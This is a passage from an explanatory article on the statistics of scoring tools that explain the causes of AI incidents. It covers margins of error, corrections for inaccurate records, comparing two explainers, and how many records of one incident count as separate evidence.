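The other precaution is to keep checking a sample. *Physician assignment of causes of death from verbal autopsies* (Rao, Kalter and colleagues, 2026) reports international advice that physicians review at least some of the deaths in each population to calibrate the software. For AI incidents, the random sample used to estimate *r* would serve the same purpose.

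### How many incidents are enough?

Even with perfect records, a small collection gives an imprecise score. If an explainer matches the record in a share *m* of *n* separate incidents, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(*m*(1 − *m*)/*n*).

For a match rate of 60%, the margin of error is about 18 points with 30 incidents, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 78%. With 300 incidents, the margin is about 6 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many incidents.

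Correcting for errors in the records widens the margin further, because the formula for *a* divides by *r* − *b*. If the records are right 70% of the time and there are five possible causes, a margin of 18 points becomes 28, and one of 6 becomes 9. These figures do not allow for any uncertainty about *r*.

It is also hard to tell two explainers apart. Suppose one matches 18 of 30 records and the other matches 21, with two records matched only by the first and five only by the second. If the explainers were equally good, a split at least this uneven across those seven records would still occur 45% of the time.

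Several records of one incident count as one incident. The 2026 decline in Claude Code led to many complaints, but it had only three known causes. An explainer that read one session log and missed the bug that deleted Claude's reasoning would probably miss it in a hundred logs.

If *k* records describe each incident, and *ρ* is the correlation between the explainer's results on records of the same incident, then *n* records are worth about

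*n*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

separate incidents. Take 300 records that describe 30 incidents, ten each. If the explainer always gets all ten right or all ten wrong, *ρ* is 1 and the records are worth 30 incidents. If *ρ* is 0.5, they are worth about 55, and the margin is 13 points instead of 6.

Extra records can still improve the answer key. If there are five possible causes and two independent records are each right 70% of the time, a cause they agree on is about 96% likely to be correct. But they would agree on only about half the incidents, probably the easier ones, so an evaluator who kept only those would need to start with roughly twice as many incidents.
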